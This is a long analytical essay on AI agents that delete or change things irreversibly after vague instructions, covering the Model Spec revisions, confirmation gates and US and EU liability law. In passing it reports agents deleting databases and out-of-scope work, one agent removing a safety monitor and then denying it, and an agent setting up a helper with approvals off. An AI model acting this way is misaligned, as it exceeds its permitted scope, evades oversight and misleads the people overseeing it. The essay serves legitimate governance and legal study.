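The change that matters most for irreversible steps is that OpenAI moved the principle on controlling and communicating side effects from root level to user level. An explicit instruction can now switch the principle off, which nobody could do under the old version. The change takes up one line in the changelog, which Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI's release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), describes it only as revised guidance.

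Mowshowitz reports that Opus, one of Anthropic's Claude models, does not see the move as a functional change, given what users could already do. There is a good case for this view, because the old principle applied "within the defined scope of autonomy", which the user helped to define. A user who wanted files permanently deleted could include that in the scope, and the root rule would not have prevented it. The default also remains in force until somebody explicitly overrides it. A user who types "free up space" has not mentioned side effects, so the agent should behave as before for most vague requests.

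Letting users set the principle aside has advantages as well. Someone working in a disposable sandbox doesn't need backups, and a firm that must destroy personal data doesn't want the agent to keep a copy. This flexibility also avoids some of the trouble that Kang and colleagues had with a fixed check on reversibility.

Mowshowitz still regrets the change, and its effect on general waivers gives that reaction some support. Suppose a product maker writes, "Finish every job as fast as possible, and don't make backups or ask for confirmation." The 2025 version required the model to disregard this instruction wherever it conflicted with the root rule. Under the new version, it can count as an explicit override, because a product maker's instructions outrank a user-level default. So the product maker may switch off the principle, even though it is now at "user level", and a user who later asks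 for more storage space may never see the instruction. OpenAI itself noted in 2025 that users may be unaware of a product maker's instructions.

Non-users are even worse off. The 2025 principle also told the agent to favor steps that disrupt them as little as possible. The car rental businesses that depended on PocketOS gave the agent no instructions and could not have agreed to a waiver. A root rule would protect people like them regardless of what the user or product maker wanted. Other root rules still forbid dangerous or illegal acts, but an agent can lose a customer's bookings without doing anything dangerous or illegal.

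An agent may also wrongly conclude that a user has waived a principle. "Clear out the old stuff and don't bother me tonight" rules out interruptions, but it doesn't mention backups or permanent deletion. A careful agent would stop sending messages but keep archiving. Most of the auto mode failures that Anthropic examined came from misjudging what the user had allowed. If nobody can waive the principle, the agent has to minimize side effects even when it makes this mistake, which limits the damage.

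OpenAI kept a related rule at root level. As Mowshowitz quotes it, the rule requires GPT to treat its side effects as real "unless explicitly instructed otherwise", even if the task looks like a test. An agent therefore can't excuse a deletion by saying it thought the database was part of a simulation. The new version also forbids GPT to get around a restriction by delegating the work. That would matter for a helper like the one GPT-6 Astra set up with all approvals turned off, if the user's settings had required approval.

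### Rules, character and human control

Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec, which he describes as a set of rules for action, with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasizes character and virtue. He thinks the 2026 rewrite may have widened the difference.

Rules and character each have an advantage when an instruction is incomplete. A rule such as "back up before an irreversible step" is easy to test, because a tester can check whether the backup exists. But rules don't cover every case, as the PocketOS agent's ban on destructive git commands showed. An agent with the character of a conscientious employee would also follow the rule's purpose. That kind of judgment is harder to test, and it is harder to predict from a description of character what the agent will do when it has nobody to ask.

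OpenAI accepts part of this argument. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* acknowledges that explicit rules will not cover everything that matters, and that trust in more autonomous systems will increasingly depend on dispositions such as respecting the agreed scope and avoiding bad surprises. It defends written rules partly because the model sees so little of the user's situation. A sufficiently intelligent model might work out the right behavior with enough research, but a rule helps it do so faster and makes its behavior easier for people to predict.

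The default rules of Claude Code's auto mode are easier to compare with the Spec than a statement of character, because they specify what counts as permission and what happens when no user is connected. But they apply to only one product, and a user can choose a looser mode.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models on 14 September 2026. The 37-page document is meant to guide models developed in 2027 and later, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Its central idea is that AI should stay under human control and not act on its own, according to *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). That principle alone doesn't determine how an agent should read a vague request. An agent that deletes folders because its user asked for more space is acting on a human's request, but it can still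 destroy the wrong files.

### Instructions to keep going

OpenAI points out that the Spec describes only the model. Users use a product built on the model, and the product's maker adds its own instructions. The maker may have good commercial reasons to discourage questions, since some people buy agents to work overnight, so it might tell the agent to continue until the job is done and make reasonable assumptions instead of asking.

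An instruction not to ask conflicts with the Spec less than it first appears to, because it removes the questions but not the duty to be careful. The agent can still archive files, make backups and leave any deletions until last. The instruction becomes a problem when the product maker also assumes that someone can correct every wrong guess later. That is usually true of code in version control, but not of files in a storage service with no archive.

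In tests by Pu and colleagues and by OpenAI, short instructions made models measurably more or less cautious. A product maker can undo much of the caution in a developer's guidelines, or add to it, with one sentence.

A better instruction for unattended work would tie persistence to whether the agent can undo its actions. It could tell the agent not to ask about choices it can undo, to ask before doing anything it can't undo, and to postpone only that step if nobody answers.

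### Guidelines ahead of the models

OpenAI stated in 2025 that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Constantin reports that it has admitted the same about the new version. She adds that OpenAI disclosed the week before the rewrite that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

OpenAI gives several reasons for the gap. Training can lag behind updates to the Spec and can accidentally teach behavior that contradicts it. Training also can't cover every situation that comes up in real use. A model may also learn to give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently in new situations.

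OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behavior no more than about three months ahead of its current models. Some gaps between the Spec and the models' behavior have lasted longer. The rule against acting outside the agreed scope has been in place since at least October 2025, but GPT-5.6 Sol clearly broke it in mid-2026 when it removed work from virtual machines its user had not named.

OpenAI has published a set of tests to track such gaps, using a few examples to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible. These tests can show whether a model has understood a rule, but not how often it breaks the rule over thousands of jobs.

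A published guideline is therefore weak evidence of what an agent will do, but much better evidence of what its developer considers desirable and expects to achieve soon, however a court might use that evidence. OpenAI treats the Spec as one of several layers of protection, alongside monitoring and policy enforcement.

### What a good guideline would settle

OpenAI has placed the Model Spec in the public domain, so anyone may copy it. Cornelißen suggests that teams using other companies' models could use it as a template for their own rules. Those teams should keep the Spec's structured scope and preference for reversible steps, and fill some gaps.

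Above all, the guidelines should state what the agent does when nobody replies. The 2025 version covers most of this with its time limit and its advice on assumptions, but its email example ends when the agent asks. An example in which the user has gone home and doesn't answer would be more useful.

The firm also needs a more careful rule about waivers than a single level of authority provides. Users should be able to waive protection for their own files if they name the action they are allowing. If a product maker switches the protection off, the product should tell users, because they bear the loss and could otherwise assume that the agent will ask. Neither users nor product makers should be able to waive protection for outsiders such as the car rental businesses.

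Finally, the examples should include cases that reasonable people would find difficult. OpenAI aims for this by preferring hard requests near the boundary between two answers. The agent that pays bills could receive an invoice from a regular supplier, with the usual bank details, for three times the usual amount. The invoice is due at midnight, paying late incurs a fee, and the user is asleep. Whether the agent should pay depends on the size of the fee, the size of the invoice and how easily the supplier would refund a mistaken payment. A worked answer would show product makers how much risk the developer expects an agent to take.

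The table compares the two versions of the Spec with the rules of auto mode.

| Document | Trigger for asking | Default when nobody answers | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Model Spec, October 2025 | Unclear goals or suspected mistakes before a costly action; any step outside the agreed scope | Make assumptions acceptable under every plausible reading, avoid significant unapproved risks, and stop at the time limit | Nobody, though the user can agree to a wider scope |
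| OpenAI, Model Spec, October 2026, as described by Cornelißen and Mowshowitz | Anything unclear, sensitive or costly; a request the user might regret | Cover several readings if possible, or choose a safer alternative | The user or the product maker can explicitly override the side-effects principle |
| Anthropic, default rules for Claude Code's auto mode | Repeated blocks on actions that the user's words don't cover | Look for a safer route; the process ends after repeated blocks if no user is connected | The user, by choosing a looser mode or allowing specific actions |

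## Is an agent that does not ask defectively designed?

A developer can change its own guidelines at any time, but a user who has lost the firm's only client records can also sue the designer. In the United States, the obvious claim is that the agent has a design defect, meaning a flaw in the product's plan that is present in every unit and makes it unreasonably dangerous. The AI lawsuits that have drawn the most attention concern chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide or delusions, according to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A user suing over deleted files has to draw on cases about buses and construction machinery instead.

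### What the user would have to prove

The best-known definition of a design defect is in section 2(b) of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998). Under the text in Open Casebook, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm, and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe. *Restatement Third, Torts*, an article on the final draft, calls this by far the most controversial provision, because in most cases the injured person must show that a safer, reasonable alternative was available at the time of sale.

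The storage agent's user could easily prove that the risk was foreseeable, because people give agents vague instructions every day and developers have seen agents act on them in their own tests. The user would not have to prove that anyone could have predicted the exact words "free up space".

The time of sale matters more for agents than for most products, because developers replace them so often. Someone whose files GPT-5.6 Sol deleted in August 2026 could not cite the more careful GPT-6 Astra as an available alternative, because it came out in September. It is easier to prove that an approval gate or an archive was available. By the time of the PocketOS deletion, Claude Code had approval prompts and Railway's dashboard had an undo period.

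An alternative design must be reasonable as well as feasible. Under the New Jersey Courts' model jury instructions, a manufacturer wins if it proves that no feasible alternative would have prevented the harm without substantially impairing the product's function. If it can't prove that, the jury must still decide whether the alternative was reasonable and whether its absence made the product not reasonably safe. The maker of an overnight agent would argue that a gate defeats the product's purpose. That is a good argument if the gate halts the whole job until morning, but a poor one if it sets aside only one step.

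Courts usually use a risk-utility test to decide what is reasonable. The test compares a design's dangers with its benefits and the cost of making it safer. In *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc.* (2019), the New York Court of Appeals repeated the seven factors that New York juries consider.

| Factor | The storage agent |
|---|---|
| Usefulness to the public and the user | High, since one sentence replaces hours of sorting |
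| Likelihood of injury | Low in any one task, but measurable over many |
| Availability of a safer design | Other products already have gates and archives |
| Potential to make it safer while keeping it functional and affordable | Depends on how often the gate interrupts |
| User's ability to avoid the harm through careful use | The user could have named the folders |
| User's awareness of the danger | Low if the designer promises that a plain sentence is enough |
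| Manufacturer's ability to spread the cost | High, through the subscription price |

The user's vagueness counts in the designer's favor here, but it is only one of seven factors. The two sides would argue mainly over the fourth.

### A gate, an archive and a million tasks

The user's lawyer would need to describe a specific design. Suppose it has two parts, both in the harness. Before an irreversible command runs, the harness checks whether the instruction identifies what the command would destroy, as "delete the folder called Scratch" does. If it doesn't, as with "free up space", the agent sets that step aside, asks for the missing fact, and continues with the rest of the job. The harness also replaces the delete tool with one that moves files to an archive for 30 days, unless the user has clearly asked for permanent deletion.

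Whether this design is worth having depends on its effect across the designer's whole fleet of agents. In a hypothetical fleet that performs one million tasks a year, agents misread their instructions in 200 tasks and destroy something worth $2,000 on average, for a total loss of $400,000. The gate asks a question in 2% of tasks, at $5 per question, and together with the archive prevents 60% of the losses. A cruder gate prevents the same share of losses but asks in 20% of tasks.

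| | Precise gate | Crude gate |
|---|---|---|
| Questions a year | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Burden of the questions | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Losses prevented | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| Net result | $140,000 gained | $760,000 lost |
| Questions for each loss prevented | 167 | 1,667 |

Only the precise gate passes the risk-utility test. The crude gate would fail even if it prevented every loss, because its questions cost more than the $400,000 at stake. The case therefore depends on a gate's precision, meaning the share of its questions that prevent a loss. With these figures, that share must be at least 1 in 400 for the gate to be worthwhile.

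A gate that stops every irreversible step, including those the user clearly asked for, is crude. In Anthropic's data, about 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. If those calls were spread evenly, such a gate would interrupt roughly a fifth of jobs with 28 tool calls. The gate that Waghmare and Sufi tested interrupted fewer than 1% of harmless runs. The user's lawyer therefore has some evidence that 2% is achievable, though the designer would want to see the gate tested on its own customers' work.

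The 60% figure is harder to defend. Only 13.6% of Anthropic's paid testers rejected a dangerous command when prompted to approve it. At that rate, the precise gate would save $54,400 a year and cost $100,000. It would need to prevent a quarter of the losses to break even. A lawyer who proposed an ordinary approval button could lose because of the designer's own data, so the alternative design should ask for the missing fact and keep an archive.

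If each of the 20,000 flagged tasks also used an archive, at the $8 assumed earlier for the storage account, the design would cost $260,000 and prevent $240,000 in losses. It would need to prevent ten more losses a year to break even. Archiving only when the user's answer is missing or unclear would be cheaper.

The result also depends on what the agents work on. If the average loss were $20,000 rather than $2,000, even the crude gate would prevent $2.4 million in losses at a cost of $1 million. The law could therefore require a gate in an agent that handles office records, even if the same gate would be excessive in one that handles test code.

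### Consumer expectations and negligence

In some states the user might not need this calculation. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the previous Restatement (1965) made manufacturers liable for products that an ordinary consumer would consider unreasonably dangerous, even if they had taken all reasonable care. This consumer-expectations test worked well for manufacturing flaws, such as a hairline crack that made a bottle explode. But when people began to sue over designs, most courts turned to some form of risk-utility test.

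Lawyers disagree about how far the change went. Sharkey writes that courts have not widely adopted the requirement of an alternative design, while others count it as the majority rule. Keating, in *Is The Third Restatement of Design Defect A Defective Product?*, says American law is still sharply divided between the two tests. Under the 1998 Restatement, consumer expectations are only one factor in weighing risks and benefits, according to FindLaw's *The 3rd Restatement of Torts*. Clune (2024) defends the older consumer expectations test as necessary, partly because under the new Restatement design claims are no longer distinct from negligence and judges can end them before a jury weighs the factors.

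An ordinary person who asks an agent to free up space probably expects it to delete something, but not the only copy of the firm's client records. That makes the older consumer-expectations test attractive to a user who sues. But people may not have settled expectations about a product this new, and any they do have could fall. After enough stories about deleted databases, a designer could argue that everyone knows agents make such mistakes. It would be perverse if a run of accidents made the next one harder to sue over. The risk-utility test avoids this problem.

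The burden of proof also varies by state. Under the California jury instruction that Ramakrishnan reproduces, once a user proves that the design caused the harm, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. That would help the storage user a great deal, because only the designer knows how often its agents misread instructions and how often a gate would interrupt.

Negligence applies whether or not the agent is a product. A jury decides whether the designer took as much care as a reasonably careful person would. In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in which a precaution is due if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. The fleet calculation is the same comparison, so the precise gate would pass and the crude one would fail here as well. But a negligence claim concerns the designer's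 conduct, so the user could show that the designer never tested the agent on incomplete instructions, or that it knew about earlier deletions and did nothing.

### Is an agent a product?

Product liability law covers products but not services, and courts have not settled which one software is. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* (2025), the judge treated the Character.AI app as a product so long as the alleged defect lay in its design rather than in ideas or expressions within it. Ramakrishnan reads the decision as holding that such chatbots are products. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reads it as leaving the question open, and notes that the case settled before the court reached the merits.

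Other rulings conflict on whether software is a product. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app was one. In 2023, a federal judge in California examined social media platforms feature by feature and treated some features as products, while a state judge there held that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims proceed. AI companies are disputing that their chatbots are products. National Law Review reports that OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a "software-based service" in its filings. Google argued in May 2026 that a chatbot's dynamic outputs are unsuitable for product liability claims, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

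These arguments are weaker for an agent that deletes files than for a chatbot. A missing gate is a fixed feature of the harness, the same for every customer, and deleting a folder does not express an idea. Google's point about changing outputs is stronger if the user complains that the model should have chosen to ask, because whether it asks varies from one run to the next.

Sharkey would drop the old distinction between products and services and let a claim proceed over anything that exposes society to grave, widespread harm. One firm's loss of its records is not grave harm in that sense, though a design that repeats the same mistake across a million tasks certainly causes widespread harm. If a court decides that the agent is a service, the user can no longer rely on consumer expectations but can still sue for negligence with much the same evidence.

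### Are lost files property damage?

A more serious obstacle is that tort law protects people's bodies and property much better than their money. Without a contract or other special relationship, a person usually can't recover "pure" economic loss, meaning a financial loss that doesn't result from an injury or damage to their property. Ramakrishnan illustrates the rule with *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), in which a dry dock carelessly damaged a steamship's propeller. The company that hired the ship lost the use of it but could not recover because it did not own the ship.

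The storage user's claim therefore depends on whether the agent damaged the firm's property. The user would say that it did, just as if it had shredded the paper originals. This is the better argument, because the firm owned something specific and useful that no longer exists. The designer would say that the disks work as well as before and that the firm has lost only the money it will spend on rebuilding its records. Ramakrishnan gives the user some indirect support by discussing a model that repeatedly enters someone's database without causing "tangible harm or data loss". Tort law offers no remedy for that intrusion, but the wording suggests that it might treat lost data differently.

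The 1998 Restatement also leaves damage to the defective product itself to contract law. The client records were clearly separate from the storage agent, so this rule doesn't apply to them. Replit could have made a stronger argument from the rule, because its platform hosted the database and its agent had built the app that used it.

The car rental businesses that lost their bookings at PocketOS would have a harder time claiming damages. If PocketOS owned the booking records, the businesses are in the same position as the company that hired the steamship. They lost a morning's trade because somebody damaged something they relied on but did not own. If the businesses owned the records, they can claim for property damage. Ownership may depend on a clause in their contract.

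Ramakrishnan proposes extending negligence law to fill such gaps. Developers would have a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. This duty fits the PocketOS case better than the storage account case. A person who found a password in an unrelated file and used it to delete a company's database might well have committed a computer crime, whereas a human assistant who deleted the wrong folders while tidying up would just have been careless. An alternative proposal in the same article would cover both cases, because it would require developers to take care not to release models that violate clear safety expectations.

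Some precedent supports such an extension. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court let victims of a banker's fraud sue the bank for negligent supervision, although their loss was purely economic. The court emphasized that the bank knew or should have known that this employee might commit fraud. A designer with test results showing that its agent acts on vague instructions is in a similar position, though carelessness with files is very different from fraud.

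### Would the user have approved the deletion anyway?

The user must also show that the missing gate caused the loss. Users approve nearly all permission prompts, so a designer could argue that this user would have approved the deletion too. In an ordinary civil case, the user must prove it more likely than not that the gate would have prevented the loss. The 13.6% rejection rate among Anthropic's testers falls far short of that standard.

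The archive is the best reply, because it works whatever the user clicks. The user then only has to prove that someone would have noticed the missing records within 30 days, which may be hard for old folders. A specific question also helps, because someone who approves most prompts by habit might still have answered correctly if the agent had asked whether another copy existed.

Courts have also relaxed the rules of proof in similar cases. When a manufacturer fails to give a warning, nobody can be sure that the injured person would have read it, so some courts presume that they would have. Ramakrishnan also cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and an accident of that kind happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it. This reasoning would apply to a designer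 that left out a gate against mistaken deletions.

These presumptions are less convincing when there is good data on what people do. Courts presumed that people heed warnings partly because they had no way of finding out whether they did. Harness makers record every prompt and response, so a designer could show that a particular user had approved the last 400 prompts within a second each. But someone reading the same log might find that all 400 were trivial, in which case the designer had trained the user to approve prompts without reading them.

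### Which designer is responsible?

An agent can have several designers. At PocketOS, Anthropic made the model, Cursor made the harness, and Railway ran the service that carried out the deletion. Product liability extends to every business in the commercial chain of distribution, so the user doesn't have to pick one. Sharkey adds that component makers can also be liable, and that developers may have supplied a defective component even if they disclaim responsibility for products built on their models. The claim against Google in *Garcia* included a theory of this sort, which AI Laws discusses.

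The harness maker is the natural defendant when a gate is missing, because a gate has to be built into the harness. A model without a gate is not obviously defective, since the same model might run in a sandbox where nothing can be lost. A plaintiff suing the model's developer would have to argue that the model guesses when it should ask, which is harder to prove and easier for the developer to blame on someone else's instructions. If a firm configured the product and told the agent never to ask, that firm should bear most of the responsibility.

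Sharkey also describes a US Supreme Court case about a manufacturer that sold turbines without the asbestos parts that another company later added. The Court held that the manufacturer could be liable for failing to warn about the asbestos. In Sharkey's reading, the manufacturer was in effect the party that could most easily have prevented the harm. With AI agents, that party is not always one of the agent's designers. A hosting company that makes every deletion recoverable for 48 hours protects its customers from deletions by any agent. But Railway did not sell or distribute Cursor's agent, so PocketOS would have had to bring a separate claim about Railway's own service.

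When several businesses are at fault, a jury can divide the loss among them. In *Fasolas*, a small tree came through the open cab of a rented loader and killed the man driving it. The jury put half the fault on the rental shop and a quarter on each of the two Bobcat companies, the manufacturer and its distributor. The Court of Appeals later ordered a new trial for the Bobcat companies.

Extending product liability can also make the wrong people liable, because it applies along the chain of distribution. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that gives away a defective model for no commercial reason and a hobbyist who puts it in a free application. If courts extended product liability to the developer, the hobbyist would be liable too. Under the ordinary rule, product liability applies to neither because neither sold or commercially distributed anything, so an injured person would have to prove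 negligence.

### Is it enough to offer the gate as an option?

Many harnesses already have a gate that users can switch on or off. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built* (1999), the New York Court of Appeals considered whether a manufacturer is liable when a buyer declined a safety feature. A school bus reversed into a driver in a parking yard. The manufacturer had offered an alarm that sounded automatically in reverse, but the bus company's president turned it down because "it screams" and the neighbors were already complaining about noise. He told his drivers to use the horn instead.

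The court ruled for the manufacturer. It held that a product is not defective for lack of an optional safety feature if three conditions are met:

1. The buyer knows the product and its use thoroughly, and actually knows that the feature is available.
2. There are normal circumstances in which the product is not unreasonably dangerous without the feature.
3. The buyer is in a position to balance the benefits and risks of going without it for the buyer's own intended use.

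A programmer who turns off approvals inside a sandbox meets all three. The owner of the storage account probably doesn't, especially if the product came with approvals off and the setting was buried in a menu. In a 2021 appeal reported by New York Courts, a truck's buyer testified that he "didn't know" a backup alarm was available, and his testimony was enough to put the manufacturer's defense in doubt.

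The second condition is hard to meet for agents that work on live data. In 2009 the same court declined, by four votes to three, to apply the exception to a loading-dock platform. Mausler, in *New York Court Weakens Product Liability Defenses*, writes that the decision may have fundamentally changed parts of the law on optional equipment, but that its economic effects remain to be seen. According to the opinion published by New York Courts, an expert had testified that workers needed to stand on the platform's extended lip for the equipment to do its job. The danger was therefore part of normal use. Vague instructions are part of normal use for an agent, so a designer would have to show that the agent handles them with reasonable safety even when the gate is off.

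*Fasolas* extends the exception to businesses that buy a product for others to use. The rental shop had bought the loader, which cost about $22,000, without an available $800 to $1,000 door that might have kept the tree out. The Court of Appeals held that a rental company may be able to judge which safety features its customers need. By the same reasoning, a firm that builds a storage product on another company's harness could count as the buyer who declined the gate. The harness maker might then escape liability, leaving the user with a claim against the firm.

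The person who gets hurt doesn't have to be the one who made the choice. The injured bus driver had no say in whether her employer bought the alarm. If a company like PocketOS knowingly turned off a gate, its customers could lose their product liability claim against the harness maker because of a decision they never heard about.

Even a user who knowingly switches off a gate may be able to answer a defense based on *Scarangella*. At Gusto, constant prompts were pushing engineers to skip permission checks. If the designer offers only the crude gate from the fleet calculation, the user has to choose between a bad gate and none, and never has the chance to decline a reasonable one. A designer that relies on that defense should therefore have to show that the gate it offered was worth using.

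### Can a published guideline be used against its author?

The expert in *Fasolas* admitted that no industry standard, publication or other expert supported his view that rented loaders needed a door. A user suing over an agent would have more support, because OpenAI's Model Spec recommends making backups, taking reversible steps and asking questions when a mistake would be serious.

The Spec is good evidence that OpenAI knew about the risk. It is weaker evidence that a safer design was feasible, because OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. A product with a working archive is much better evidence of feasibility than a document saying agents should use one. The confirmation policy that cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unintended outcomes by more than half is also better evidence than the Spec.

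A developer's published guideline should not set the legal standard by itself. A developer may aim higher than the law requires, and if every shortfall counted as a defect, ambitious developers would face more liability than those that published nothing. A jury can still consider the guideline when deciding what reasonable care involves. The guideline might matter more under the consumer-expectations test, since a user could reasonably expect an agent to behave as its developer says it should.

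Ramakrishnan would go further where developers have made promises to governments. Several developers have voluntarily committed to guard against models that commit fraud or similar wrongs, and governments may have held back from regulating them partly because of this. Ramakrishnan would therefore not let developers deny that they have a duty to take such care, even if the injured person never heard of the commitment. The argument is harder to apply to the Model Spec, because OpenAI did not write it in exchange for anything.

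Developers may respond by publishing less. Ramakrishnan warns that a company's testing records can help it prove it was careful, but can also help an injured person prove it knew about the danger, which could lead to punitive damages. This gives developers more reason to cut back system cards than guidelines. OpenAI's admission that GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded users' intentions more often than its predecessor would be very useful to a plaintiff, and OpenAI could have left it out.

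American evidence law addresses a similar problem. If a manufacturer improves a product after an accident, federal courts generally don't let the injured person use the improvement to prove that the old design was defective, because that would discourage improvements. They may allow it as proof that the improvement was feasible if the manufacturer disputes that. Courts could treat a developer's guidelines similarly, as evidence of what it knew and could do but not as the standard it had to meet. Developers would then have less reason to stay silent, though they would still risk punitive damages for dangers they had documented and ignored.

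### Two proposals for judging a vague instruction

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence should be the main basis for holding AI developers liable, and that product liability should at most supplement it. Negligence covers cases that product liability misses, such as harm from an agent that a developer uses internally and never sells. It also focuses the jury on how the developer tested and released the model, rather than mainly on the finished product. Finally, it takes account of benefits to people other than the developer. If developers had to pay for every loss but received only part of the benefit, they might withhold useful features.

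In the fleet example, even with the precise gate and the archive, 80 misreadings a year would still destroy something, for a total loss of $160,000. Under negligence, a designer that had taken reasonable care would owe the affected users nothing. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne questions more generally whether negligence is adequate for agents whose risks reasonable care cannot eliminate.

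Ramakrishnan would borrow a malfunction doctrine from product liability to make negligence easier to prove. If a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, the injured person could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. This would help because few outsiders have the expertise to explain what a developer did wrong, and many of those who do have worked for AI companies or depend on them for access. The deletion at PocketOS would probably count as a malfunction. The storage agent's mistake might not, because the user asked for more space and deleting old folders is one way to provide it. A user has to rely more on the alternative design when a vague instruction seems to permit what the agent did.

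*Acting with AI*, a June 2026 paper by Yiheng Yao, starts from the relationship between the user and the agent. It would have courts read the log of the interaction and ask four things about the harmful step:

1. Did the user set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of smaller goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared scope and permissions?
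4. Did it cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by being irreversible or affecting outsiders?

Yao compares an agent whose step was a means to the user's goal to an independent contractor, whom a client tells what to achieve but not how. The client usually isn't liable for the contractor's careless methods. Yao compares an agent that substituted a goal of its own to an employee on a "frolic", an outing of their own for which the employer is not responsible. In that case, the developer would be strictly liable for a design that let the agent pursue its own goal without checking with the user.

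The storage agent's deletion was a means to the user's goal and within its permissions, but it was irreversible and nobody confirmed it. Under *Acting with AI*, the user's general request would not amount to approval, and the designer could be liable for leaving out a confirmation step. In a similar example from Yao, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the Davos forum, and it agreed to a sponsorship of about $31,000 while he slept. The PocketOS deletion is harder to classify because the answer depends on whether the log connects the deletion to the staging task, but the lack of confirmation counts against the designer either way.

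The comparison with contractors is imperfect because that rule covers whether a client must pay an outsider whom the contractor has harmed, such as a car rental business, not whether the client can recover its own loss. To recover its loss, the storage firm must still show that the product was defective or its designer was careless.

Yao's proposed standard for a "Reasonable Agent" would require the agent to get confirmation before any high-risk action, show how certain its advice is, check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that reveal any tampering. Missing logs would count against whoever controlled them. A user who knowingly chose an autonomous mode might recover less, but the standard is stricter on designers than *Scarangella* because the user's choice would not excuse them for every consequential act.

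According to Yao, one advantage is that a court can check for these features without judging the model's outputs. But the crude gate in the fleet example would pass such a check, although it asks ten times as many questions as the precise one and costs more than it saves. The paper does call for gates proportionate to the risk, and acknowledges that users may get used to confirming everything. To judge whether a gate is proportionate, a court would need to know how often it interrupts and how many losses it prevents, and the designer has most of that information.

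## Should the law fix a rule or leave the question to courts?

A court hears a design-defect claim only after the files are gone. A legislature could instead tell designers in advance when an agent must ask. As of early December 2026, none of the main laws in the United States or the European Union does this for an ordinary office agent, although an American statute from 1999 comes fairly close.

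### A chance to prevent or correct the error

That statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 10 covers mistakes people make when dealing with another party's "electronic agent", which in 1999 usually meant something like an online order form. Suppose a customer wants 100 widgets but types 1,000, and the seller's program accepts the order at once. Under state versions such as the Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, the customer can undo the order if the program gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must tell the seller promptly, return or destroy the goods as the seller reasonably instructs, and not have benefited from them.

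Under Section 10, a seller who leaves out a confirmation step may lose the sale, although the step isn't required. The drafters suggested a screen that repeats the order, or a message that the customer must accept before the order goes through. The parties can't waive this protection.

Few users of AI agents could rely on section 10 directly. It covers only slips made by a person. The drafters left a program's misreadings to contract terms and the general law of mistake. The section also applies only when the person is dealing with somebody else's agent, so it wouldn't help a user whose own shopping agent ordered 1,000 widgets by mistake. Canceling the legal effect of an order also wouldn't restore lost client records.

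The phrase "prevention or correction" is still useful because it lets the designer choose between having the agent ask before it acts and letting the user undo the action afterwards. Keeping an archive that users can restore from would meet this requirement as well as requiring their approval first.

### Europe's new liability law

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies to products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law. Its definition of a product includes software, while American courts are still divided on whether software is a product.

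A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. The injured person doesn't have to propose an alternative design. Courts consider how the maker presents the product and how people will foreseeably use it, so a designer that advertises an agent as understanding plain sentences will find it hard to argue that giving it a vague instruction is misuse. A better product on the market doesn't by itself make an older one defective. But a designer that still controls its software through updates can be liable for failing to supply one that safety requires. For an agent that changes every few weeks, this is stricter than judging only the design at the time of sale.

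The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the designer to disclose relevant evidence, possibly including logs and test results. The court presumes a defect if the designer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person needs to show only that a defect is likely. The designer can rebut any of these presumptions.

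None of this would help the storage firm, because only natural persons can claim for their losses under the directive, and it excludes data used for professional purposes. The firm would have to sue under national contract or negligence law, which the directive doesn't change. If the same agent erased the only copies of a family's photographs, the family could claim. The outcome is less clear for a self-employed photographer who keeps family pictures and client work in one folder. The directive excludes physical property only if it is used "exclusively" for work, but the exclusion for data omits that word, so courts will have to decide how to treat mixed files.

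### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires designers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it in a safe state, and stay alert to the tendency to trust it too much.

This is mainly a duty to make intervention possible. The article contains one fixed confirmation rule, for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The rule works because it covers one kind of decision, with a clear moment to check. An agent that tidies files has no such moment. An ordinary storage agent also isn't high-risk.

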